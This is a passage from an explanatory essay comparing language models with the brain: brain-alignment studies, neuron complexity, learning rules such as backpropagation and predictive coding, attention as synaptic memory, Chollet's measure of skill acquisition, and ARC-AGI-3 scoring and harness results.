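| Size of model (Pythia family) | 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) | 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
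| Context given to Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.19 (not significant) | 1,000 words | 0.93 |

The gains levelled off in larger models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, matched the brain only slightly better than a version with 3 billion, so a frontier model from 2026 would not necessarily match it more closely.

This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than a single brain score because it covers several steps. The two players of the cup game reach the same final answer, but halfway through, one has an arrangement of cups and the other has a set of merged swaps. Still, a correlation across nine layers shows only that the peaks come in order, not that the brain and the model do the same thing between them. Information about the word itself could also come first in both simply because any system has to identify a word before it can work out what the word means in context. Raugel and colleagues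 leave open whether the order comes from the models' training objective or from the structure of language.

The results for Mamba and RecurrentGemma make it unlikely that the match depends on the transformer's design. Raugel and colleagues compare the match to the wings of bats and birds, which evolved independently. If they are right, systems with different architectures can arrive at similar stages of processing and use the same algorithm.

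### Word meaning or sentence meaning?

A model might match the brain because both combine words into sentences in the same way, or only because both represent the meanings of individual words. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tried to distinguish these explanations using fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. They compared FastText, which gives every word one fixed vector, with a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer that uses the context on both sides of a word. FastText gives "case" the same vector in "violin case" and "court case", while BERT's vector depends on the rest of the sentence.

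FastText, which ignores context, matched brain activity as well as or better than BERT in all three languages, which suggests that the match did not come mainly from processing context. The researchers held out whole ten-minute sections of the story for testing, so randomly mixed splits cannot explain the result. Deeper layers of BERT also did not match progressively higher areas of the brain. Context still contributed, since in English BERT's last layer explained activity that its input vectors did not in 46 of 416 brain regions, and no region showed the reverse.

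These findings conflict less with the MEG study than they seem to. The scanner took one image every two seconds, which is too slow to separate the stages of the response to a single word. BERT also received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. Raugel and colleagues found that the match between the order of layers and the timing of brain responses kept improving noticeably up to about 50 words of context, and was much weaker in models that, like BERT, read in both directions. The two studies are therefore compatible if layers correspond roughly to moments in the brain's response but not to a sequence of brain areas. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports that, in electrode recordings, GPT-2's context-sensitive vectors did predict brain activity better than fixed ones.

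Ordinary stories are a poor test of sentence structure because sentences with different meanings usually contain different words. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) therefore wrote 108 sentences, including some that use the same words in a different order. Two examples are "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read each sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner.

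Fodor and colleagues calculated how similar the brain's responses were for every pair of sentences, did the same for each model's vectors, and correlated the two sets of similarities, without fitting a linear map. The table covers the 918 pairs that shared many of their words. For the last column, a separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with human ratings |
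|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Vectors from five transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of each sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as agent or recipient | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | not tested | 0.838 |
| Human ratings | about 0 | – |

The transformers' vectors for sentences with swapped roles were too similar, and the two methods that represent roles explicitly matched brain activity better. But all the positive correlations with brain activity were tiny, and people's own judgements of meaning did not correlate with brain activity at all. The brain patterns must therefore reflect much besides judged meaning, so the transformers' low score is hard to interpret.

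Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers encode who did what to whom. They dispute only that a transformer combines this information into a representation of the whole sentence as the brain does. Their results do not show that LLMs miss this information. When prompted directly, GPT-4, already an old model, came closest to the human ratings, and the method that best matched the brain used GPT-4 to label the roles. The five transformers in the study were mostly small models such as ERNIE 2.0 (Dolan, 2026, *Human brains track who did what to whom*).

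### What the match depends on

Parra's controls test whether a transformer needs training on language to get a high brain score. Three of the controls were trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences, as BERT was trained to do with text. Their brain scores were 0.03 or less, compared with 0.23 for the weakest model trained on language. So the architecture and the gap-filling task are not enough without exposure to language.

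These controls do not rule out the problem with mixed splits. Parra used passages from one of the datasets in the 2021 study and does not state whether whole passages were held out. A language model gives sentences on the same topic similar vectors, which would help it if sentences from one passage appeared in both the fitting and test data. A protein model would get no such help because its vectors do not reflect the topic.

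Parra also removed the signals that tell a transformer where each word is in the sentence, and scores fell by up to 0.4. This could mean that word order is important to the match, or that a model trained with these signals works badly without them.

Training on language doesn't guarantee a close match to the brain either. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately trained BERT to match brain recordings less well. On recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, the match dropped significantly for six participants, with no significant change in the model's ability to predict text. A model can evidently predict text just as well with less brain-like representations, though its other language abilities might suffer.

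*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the strictest test so far. To pass, a model must beat simple baselines and scrambled versions of itself, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in the right places when researchers remove a particular mechanism, and come close to the noise ceiling. None of the 146 comparisons passed. The model beat the simple baseline in 196 of 414 prediction tests, but controls such as random numbers or the model's own vectors shifted in time explained the advantage. The test may be too strict, because in one dataset, recordings from one person also failed to reproduce the pattern in another person's brain. In a different dataset, however, repeated recordings passed.

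### From representation to algorithm

Brain recordings indicate that models trained on language come to represent some of the same information as the brain, and they seem to build it up in a broadly similar order. Yang and colleagues call this "predictive correspondence" and distinguish it from "computational equivalence", which would require both systems to reach that information through the same steps.

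Interventions would be better evidence that models and brains carry out the same steps. Doctors have long learned about language in the brain from injuries and electrical stimulation, and researchers can similarly disable or amplify parts of a model. Tosato and colleagues argue that comparable effects in the two systems would suggest equivalent algorithms. For instance, if disabling one component made a model confuse the cameraman with the director, researchers could look for a brain region where damage causes the same mistake but leaves vocabulary intact.

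Even if brains and language models used the same algorithm to understand sentences, they could still differ in how they learn new skills. These studies compare adults who already know a language with models whose weights no longer change, so they show something about what each has learned, but not how quickly either could learn something else.

Neuroscientists also disagree about foundation models of the brain, which are large networks trained on brain recordings instead of text. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models this year. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

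The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* argues that larger models, more computing and more data can uncover the principles behind brain function. There is good reason to expect such models at least to predict neural activity. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that groups of neurons show similar patterns of activity across individuals and often across related tasks, so a network can learn these patterns from pooled data. Sceptics reply that a network could predict every neuron's activity by a method the brain does not use, and scientists would then understand neither the network nor the brain.

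That objection is right about prediction alone, but scientists can also experiment on such a model, which can make it more useful than a brain score. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of a mouse's visual cortex that was trained on recordings of mice watching action films and predicts how neurons will respond to new images. Researchers could switch off part of the twin, see what changes, and then try the same intervention in a mouse.

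## How neurons, wiring and learning rules differ

Even if a trained brain and a trained LLM represent a sentence in similar ways, one could still have parts that help it learn faster. Biological neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, their signals run in loops, and synapses probably don't change by backpropagation. Some people also think evolution gave the brain a better learning algorithm and innate circuits to steer it. Any of these differences could limit what a system can learn, change how much data and computing it needs, or just be another way of building the same thing.

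### How much one neuron can do

A unit in a transformer's feed-forward block multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. In a pyramidal neuron, the most common excitatory cell in the cortex, the effect of one input depends on which neighbouring inputs are active. This happens because many of its synapses have NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the voltage around them is already high.

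Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how hard a cortical neuron is to imitate. They simulated a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex in detail, fed it random spikes, and trained an artificial network to predict its voltage and output spikes millisecond by millisecond. This took a network with seven layers, whereas a network with one hidden unit was enough to imitate a textbook model neuron that only adds up its inputs. According to the journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the pyramidal neuron took five to eight layers, but one hidden layer was enough after the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation.

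Most of the successful networks had about 1,000 units, but this does not show that a biological neuron is equivalent to a thousand artificial ones. The number of layers or units a network needs is not a clear measure of complexity, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). The size needed also depends heavily on the kind of network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives the seven-layer network's size as 9.2 million parameters and notes that four layers did almost as well. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell with about 8,000 parameters, using a recurrent unit whose memories fade at different speeds.

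If imitating each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons took 8,000 parameters, the whole cortex would need about 130 trillion, or 46 times as many as K3 has. At 9.2 million parameters per neuron, it would need more than 50,000 times as many as K3. Both figures could be too low, because the researchers imitated a simulated neuron and a real one may do more. Human neurons also seem harder to imitate than rat neurons, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*.

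None of this limits what a transformer can learn, because the same experiments show that enough simple units can compute what a complex neuron does. For instance, some dendrites respond most strongly to inputs that barely reach their threshold and more weakly to larger ones. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that this lets them detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, which a two-layer network can also do but a single-layer perceptron can't.

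Complex units might still make better use of a limited number of parameters. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia articles, varying the number of neurons and their complexity. For a fixed total number of parameters, neurons of intermediate complexity did best. When the researchers quadrupled that total, the best network went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. The networks were small, and networks with the same number of parameters can take very different times to run on a real chip. The result suggests that very simple units waste some parameters, but it gives no example of a skill they cannot learn.

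### Loops and continuous time

The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls transformers "timeless". The brain keeps track of time through activity that continues from one moment to the next, while a transformer receives each word's position as a label. In the essay's example, ChatGPT could not follow an instruction to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, unless it ran code.

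Engineers gave up loops because loops made training difficult. In an older recurrent network, the error signal has to travel back through every time step, and it tends to shrink or explode on the way. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it is left after a hundred steps. Attention links distant words directly, so the signal has a shorter path, and a transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once. Both changes helped transformers learn from so much text.

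The contrast is also weaker than it was, because 69 of K3's layers keep a running state that passes information from one token to the next, which makes them recurrent in the ordinary sense. But the output token is still the only route from K3's higher layers back to its lower ones, and it carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 160,000 entries, a typical size. The brain's return connections carry the activity of very many neurons. A chain of thought can supply the missing serial depth, but it may need many tokens.

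In experiments by Spieler and colleagues, adding recurrent connections kept improving predictions long after adding input connections had stopped helping. These networks had no attention, so they relied on recurrent connections and the memory inside each neuron to retain earlier text. The result therefore does not show that transformers need more recurrent connections.

Continuous time matters most for skills that depend on timing, such as drumming. The software around a model can give it a clock, and the model can learn to use it. But a model that takes a second to make each decision cannot practise anything that requires a reaction within a tenth of a second. Faster hardware or a smaller model would help, without a change to the architecture.

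### Which connection was to blame?

When a network makes a mistake, its learning rule has to determine which connections to change. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the output. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated the method's power in 1986, according to the University of Houston.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a drawback of this rule with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. A network of four neurons can model this. A neuron representing the sight of the river has activity 1 and drives a hidden neuron through weight w₁. The hidden neuron drives a "sound" neuron through w₂ and a "smell" neuron through w₃. All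 three weights start at 1, so the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell. The correct values are 0 and 1, so the errors are −1 for sound and 0 for smell.

Backpropagation changes w₂ in proportion to the sound error times the hidden activity. To find the change in w₁, it sends both errors back, multiplies each by the weight it passes through, and adds them. With a step size of 0.2, w₁ and w₂ both fall to 0.8, and w₃ stays at 1. The next time the bear sees the river, the network predicts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for sound, which is an improvement. But its prediction for smell also falls to 0.8, so the bear is less sure of smelling salmon even though its earlier prediction was correct.

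The example also shows why a brain can't easily run backpropagation. The change in w₁ depends on w₂, the strength of a synapse further along the path. Signals cross a synapse in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections to carry errors back, with strengths that match the first set. It would also have to store each neuron's original activity while the errors returned. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes several alternatives that are more plausible for a brain, including feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections to which the forward weights adapt.

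In predictive coding, another candidate, each neuron has its own error, which is the difference between its activity and what its inputs predict. During learning, the input and target output set the activity at the two ends of the network, and the activity of the hidden neurons settles at the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Each weight then changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the receiving neuron's error. Both quantities could plausibly be available at the synapse.

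In the bear's network, the hidden activity h settles at ⅔, the value that minimizes (h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)². The errors are then −⅓ for the hidden neuron, −⅔ for sound and +⅓ for smell, so w₃ rises while w₁ and w₂ fall. A step size of 0.5 lowers the sound prediction to 0.65, about as far as backpropagation did, but leaves the smell prediction at 0.93 instead of 0.8. Song and colleagues call this principle prospective configuration, because the neurons first take on the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to preserve it.

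In simulations, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when data were scarce, when tasks changed, and when the network had to update after every example, as an animal must. It also reproduced results from learning experiments with people and rats that backpropagation did not. However, the simulated networks were small, and LLM developers average each update over many examples, so the side effects of one example can be offset by others. Letting the neurons settle before every update also takes extra computation.

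Predictive coding and backpropagation are more similar than this contrast suggests. Suppose the bear's network kept its original predictions, and so its original errors of −1 for sound and 0 for smell, while the hidden neuron settled. The hidden neuron's error would then be −1. If the weight changes also used its original activity of 1, predictive coding would change every weight exactly as backpropagation does. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, regard the two as similar solutions to the same problem. Their model of the cortex has one group of neurons for representations and another for errors. It approximates backpropagation in continuous time without a separate backward phase, and it doesn't need a strict hierarchy of areas.

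Several kinds of animal have neurons that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for a teaching signal that differs from one neuron to the next. They trained mice to control two intermingled groups of four or five neurons, and found such signals in the neurons' dendrites. This is evidence that the brain doesn't learn only from one global signal such as reward. It doesn't distinguish backpropagation from predictive coding, since both need separate errors for separate neurons.

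### Hinton's change of mind

Even if the brain's learning rule differs from backpropagation, it isn't necessarily better. Hinton long assumed it was, but Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying he no longer believes neural networks will improve by becoming more like brains. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he now suspects that backpropagation may learn more from the same amount of experience than the brain's rule does.

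One of his reasons has little to do with the learning rule. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, Hinton points out that many copies of a digital network can each study different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy learns from all the data. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. But identical digital copies trained by predictive coding could pool their changes too.

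Hinton also compares the amount of experience with the number of connections. In an interview with AIhub, he estimates that a person's eyes come to rest on something about 10 billion times in a life. With 100 trillion synapses, that is 10,000 synapses for each glance. LLMs reverse this ratio. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or some 15 tokens per weight. So the brain has to learn from little experience with many connections, while backpropagation in an LLM has to fit a huge amount of experience into comparatively few. Backpropagation's success in LLMs is therefore weak evidence about how well it would handle the brain's task.

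Backpropagation can work to some extent with the brain's ratio of parameters to training examples. Hinton tried it at that ratio on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. He agreed with an interviewer that this kind of learning works, although some sophisticated statisticians say it can't, and he attributed its success to early stopping, which means ending the training before the network fits its examples too closely. A fair comparison would give both learning rules the same large network and the same limited experience. Song and colleagues made that comparison only at a small scale, where the more brain-like rule did better.

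### Did evolution find a better algorithm?

Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that the brain has a much more powerful learning algorithm than LLMs do. On this view, the cortex starts out more or less random and runs nearly the same algorithm everywhere. Older structures beneath it, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain innate circuits that steer the learning through drives and rewards. The argument runs roughly as follows:

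1. A single brain design, not very different from a chimpanzee's, invented farming, science and rockets, for which evolution could hardly have prepared it.
2. The genome is too small to contain those skills, so it must specify a fairly simple algorithm that can learn them.
3. Nobody can yet reproduce this algorithm. Dozens of theories about the six layers of the cortex contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toys.
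4. So there is a powerful learning algorithm still to discover, and LLMs don't have it.

Byrnes guesses that a learning algorithm like the cortex's could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that went into LLMs in 2022. If he is right, the difference between the cortex and an LLM greatly affects how much computing learning takes.

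The first premise is a little too strong, since farming grew out of techniques that hunter-gatherers already used to encourage useful plants. The last step is a bigger problem, because the brain's algorithm could be close to one that engineers already use even though neuroscientists haven't managed to describe it. The small genome doesn't count against LLMs either, because a transformer and its training procedure also fit into a few pages of instructions. Models built from those instructions have proved new theorems, as with Anthropic's computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP in November.

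Several readers replied to Byrnes that the cortex and a transformer do much the same thing, building a huge predictive model from experience. One of them, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, expected the important gap to be in the subcortical structures, which have no counterpart in an LLM. If so, general intelligence might require adding to an LLM rather than replacing it. Another quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who said machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Millidge also helped develop prospective configuration, a theory in which the cortex does not learn by backpropagation. Both claims can be true if the cortex and the transformer learn to compute similar things but change their connections in different ways.

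Recurrent designs such as Mamba perform about as well as transformers, but this doesn't show that the details of an architecture matter little, because developers train all of these networks by backpropagation, mostly to predict text. If the networks share a limit on their abilities, it could come from this common training, as Byrnes suspects.

The innate steering is easier to relate to current practice. An LLM's developers do part of what a child's drives do when they choose its training data and the graders that reward it. A child who gets bored with an easy puzzle moves on to a harder one without anyone arranging it. Such steering would mainly affect which skills a learner practises and how soon, and would have less effect on which skills its network could acquire. Byrnes gives a good reason to look for a better algorithm, but we can only guess how large its advantage would be until someone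 builds one.

### Attention as a memory made of synapses

According to The Transmitter's essay, attention is awkward for neurons because it multiplies one set of activities (the query) by another (the keys), while neurons normally multiply activity by the strength of a synapse. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) explains how ordinary synapses can nevertheless get the same result.

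Suppose someone leaves a violin in the hall and an umbrella in the kitchen. Two key neurons represent the places, with activity (1, 0) for the hall and (0, 1) for the kitchen. Two value neurons represent the objects, with activity (3, 1) for the violin and (0, 2) for the umbrella. Every key neuron has a synapse onto every value neuron, and all the synapses start at zero. Storing a memory strengthens each synapse by the product of the activities of the two neurons it connects, which neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. After both memories are stored, the synapses from the hall neuron have strengths 3 and 1, and those from the kitchen neuron have strengths 0 and 2.

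Later, a blurry glimpse of the hall produces the query (0.9, 0.1). The first value neuron receives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and the second receives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The result, (2.7, 1.1), is 0.9 times the violin plus 0.1 times the umbrella, a sum of values weighted by how well each key matches the query. In symbols, the synapses hold M = Σₙ kₙᵀvₙ, and the query retrieves qM = Σₙ (q·kₙ)vₙ. The keys are already part of the synapses, so no neuron has to multiply a query by a key.

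Unlike the synaptic version, standard attention exponentiates the match scores, which makes the best match stand out more, and keeps every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text. The synaptic version adds all its memories into the same connections, so its size stays constant, but memories with similar keys interfere with one another. The K3 layers with a fixed-size state are closer to the synaptic version than to standard attention.

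Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus and nearby areas store the keys while the neocortex stores the values, much as a book's index is separate from its text. This would explain why people can suddenly recall something they thought they had forgotten. The memory would have been there all along, but earlier cues did not match its key. It is still unclear how the brain would learn suitable keys or sharpen the matches. One proposal is that astrocytes, a type of support cell, do part of this work.

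An earlier paper, Whittington and colleagues' *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), also makes a comparison with the hippocampus. It describes a transformer that learned its own position codes and updated them step by step, instead of using fixed ones as a standard design would. The altered network developed units that behave like place cells, which fire at one location, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced ones. The researchers base their case on the claim that the altered transformer is mathematically close to existing models of the hippocampus, rather than on this resemblance, so the comparison is only as good as those models.

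*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) suggests that a transformer corresponds to the hippocampus rather than to a whole brain, so a general intelligence would need other components around it. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, sees no strong analogy between any part of a transformer and the brain, apart from the basic idea of simple neurons that pass signals through connections. For example, transformers have no spikes and no variety of synapses. They disagree partly because *The Giant Hippocampus* compares functions, while Popescu-Belis mostly compares parts.

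A language model can also be designed to resemble the brain. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with one set of connections that training fixes and another that changes as the model reads. The changing connections, or synapses, hold all of the model's memory of the current text. When one neuron is active before another, the synapse between them grows by the product of their activities, so the first neuron will excite the second more strongly later in the text. The researchers found individual synapses that strengthened whenever a particular concept came up.

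The Dragon Hatchling, tested with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size trained on the same data. At these sizes, a model could replace standard attention with a local, Hebbian memory without an obvious loss in performance. The result provides little evidence about frontier models, since K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters as the largest version tested. The Dragon Hatchling resembles the brain mainly in how it processes its current text, because its fixed connections, which hold its general knowledge, still come from a separate training stage.

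## What skill acquisition is and how it is measured

A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. A child who started chess last week plays it badly but could learn draughts in an afternoon. The child is better at acquiring skills, even though the program is more skilled at chess. Most tests show only the program's advantage because they measure a system's current performance, not the learning needed to reach it.

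In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence. With enough effort, developers can reach almost any level of skill at one task by writing the solution into the program or training it on enough examples. Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

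### Chollet's definition

In simplified form, a learner's efficiency on one task is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is its average efficiency over a chosen range of tasks. The full formula also gives more weight to valuable tasks and higher levels of skill, and averages over the different courses of practice that could lead to the skill. Chollet measures all three terms against the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

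- Priors are the share of that program's information that the learner has before it starts.
- Experience is the share it receives during practice. Data that are irrelevant, or that repeat what the learner already knows, add nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that the practice examples leave open. If the test closely resembles the practice, this is near zero, and memorising is enough.

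Suppose a game requires a program of 1,000 bits and has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Ana starts with 200 of those bits and gets 300 more from playing, so her efficiency is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. Ben has played many similar games, so he starts with 700 bits and needs 100 more, which gives 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.75. Ben learns the game with less practice, but Ana is the more efficient learner on this definition because Ben already had most of the program.

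Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real learner, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task and nobody can measure how much of that program a brain or an LLM already contains. A practical test can only approximate the definition by using new tasks that require little prior knowledge and measuring how much practice the learner needs.

Chollet's first attempt, ARC-AGI-1, was a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The learner saw a few pairs of grids, worked out the rule that turned the first of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. In 2025, ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet later co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the best competition entry in 2025 solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and the best in 2026 solved 91%.

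By then the puzzles had become a less reliable measure of learning. The foundation's launch paper for the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them. In Chollet's terms, this adds to the model's priors, so a high score may reflect earlier practice more than efficient learning.

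### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise covers only how to reply. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

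The designers tried to make games that require no priors beyond a basic understanding of objects, simple geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another, using a test in the spirit of Chollet's definition. If one program could play two games and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. Random play had to win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for opening levels. Of the games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 private ones to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

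About 500 members of the public tested the games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished, and could try each game only once. ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried the hardest.

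### How the scoring works

A model's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Reasoning and calculations don't count as actions, because they leave the game unchanged.

Suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A model completes the first four in 10, 25, 60 and 40 actions and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 100% and 0. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0)/15, or about 47%. The overall result is the average of all game scores. A model that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which offsets a weaker level. But its score for a game can't exceed the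 weighted share of levels it completed, which is 10/15 here.

At first, the human baseline h was the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. In April, soon after launch, ARC Prize switched to the median among players who completed the level, because one person's lucky early choice could make the old baseline almost unbeatable. It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115% of the baseline. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

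The effect could be larger for a strong player. If the second-best person needed 20 actions and the median person 25, a model that took 25 would score 64% on the old baseline and 100% on the new one. All scores from July onwards use the median, which is still a fairly demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who failed the level.

Squaring makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that needs four times as many actions as the baseline gets 6%. If it halves its actions it gets 25%, and if it halves them again it gets 100%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. *momom2's shortform* objects that the formula penalizes below-human play for no good reason and is informative mainly for models that are already close to human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring on the grounds that, without it, a model could score 50% while using twice as many actions as a person. Squaring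 is reasonable for identifying human-level play, but it makes the test a poor guide to how far the early models were from human performance.

### Eight months of scores

At launch, the best leading model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the highest verified score was still 1.5% at the end of June. Scores then rose quickly. The table below shows results on the private games, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*, with the November standard-harness score from Faisal.

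| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Other companies' models are close behind. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% in November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. Fable 5.2 also has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

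But many recent models do badly. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. If Astra is a transformer, as almost every leading LLM is, the architecture can support this kind of learning but doesn't guarantee it. The models also differ in size and training, and developers can run them with different harnesses.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses that differ in what the model retains between turns. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning. When the record gets too long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces earlier work with a compressed version.

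OpenAI had already shown how much these two settings matter. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematics problem, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The company's researchers examined its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

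The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 frames.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when researchers kept Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it produced a sixth as much output. The researchers estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

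The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 played the private games, which are harder than the public ones Sol played. The article also quotes a response from Chollet, who objects to harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

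ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The costs are to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
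| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

When its reasoning was preserved between turns, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting. When it wasn't, the score depended heavily on how much the model could reason afresh each turn, although it scored much higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this exception, but one possibility is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

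With the standard harness, the run without reasoning cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used half as many tokens.

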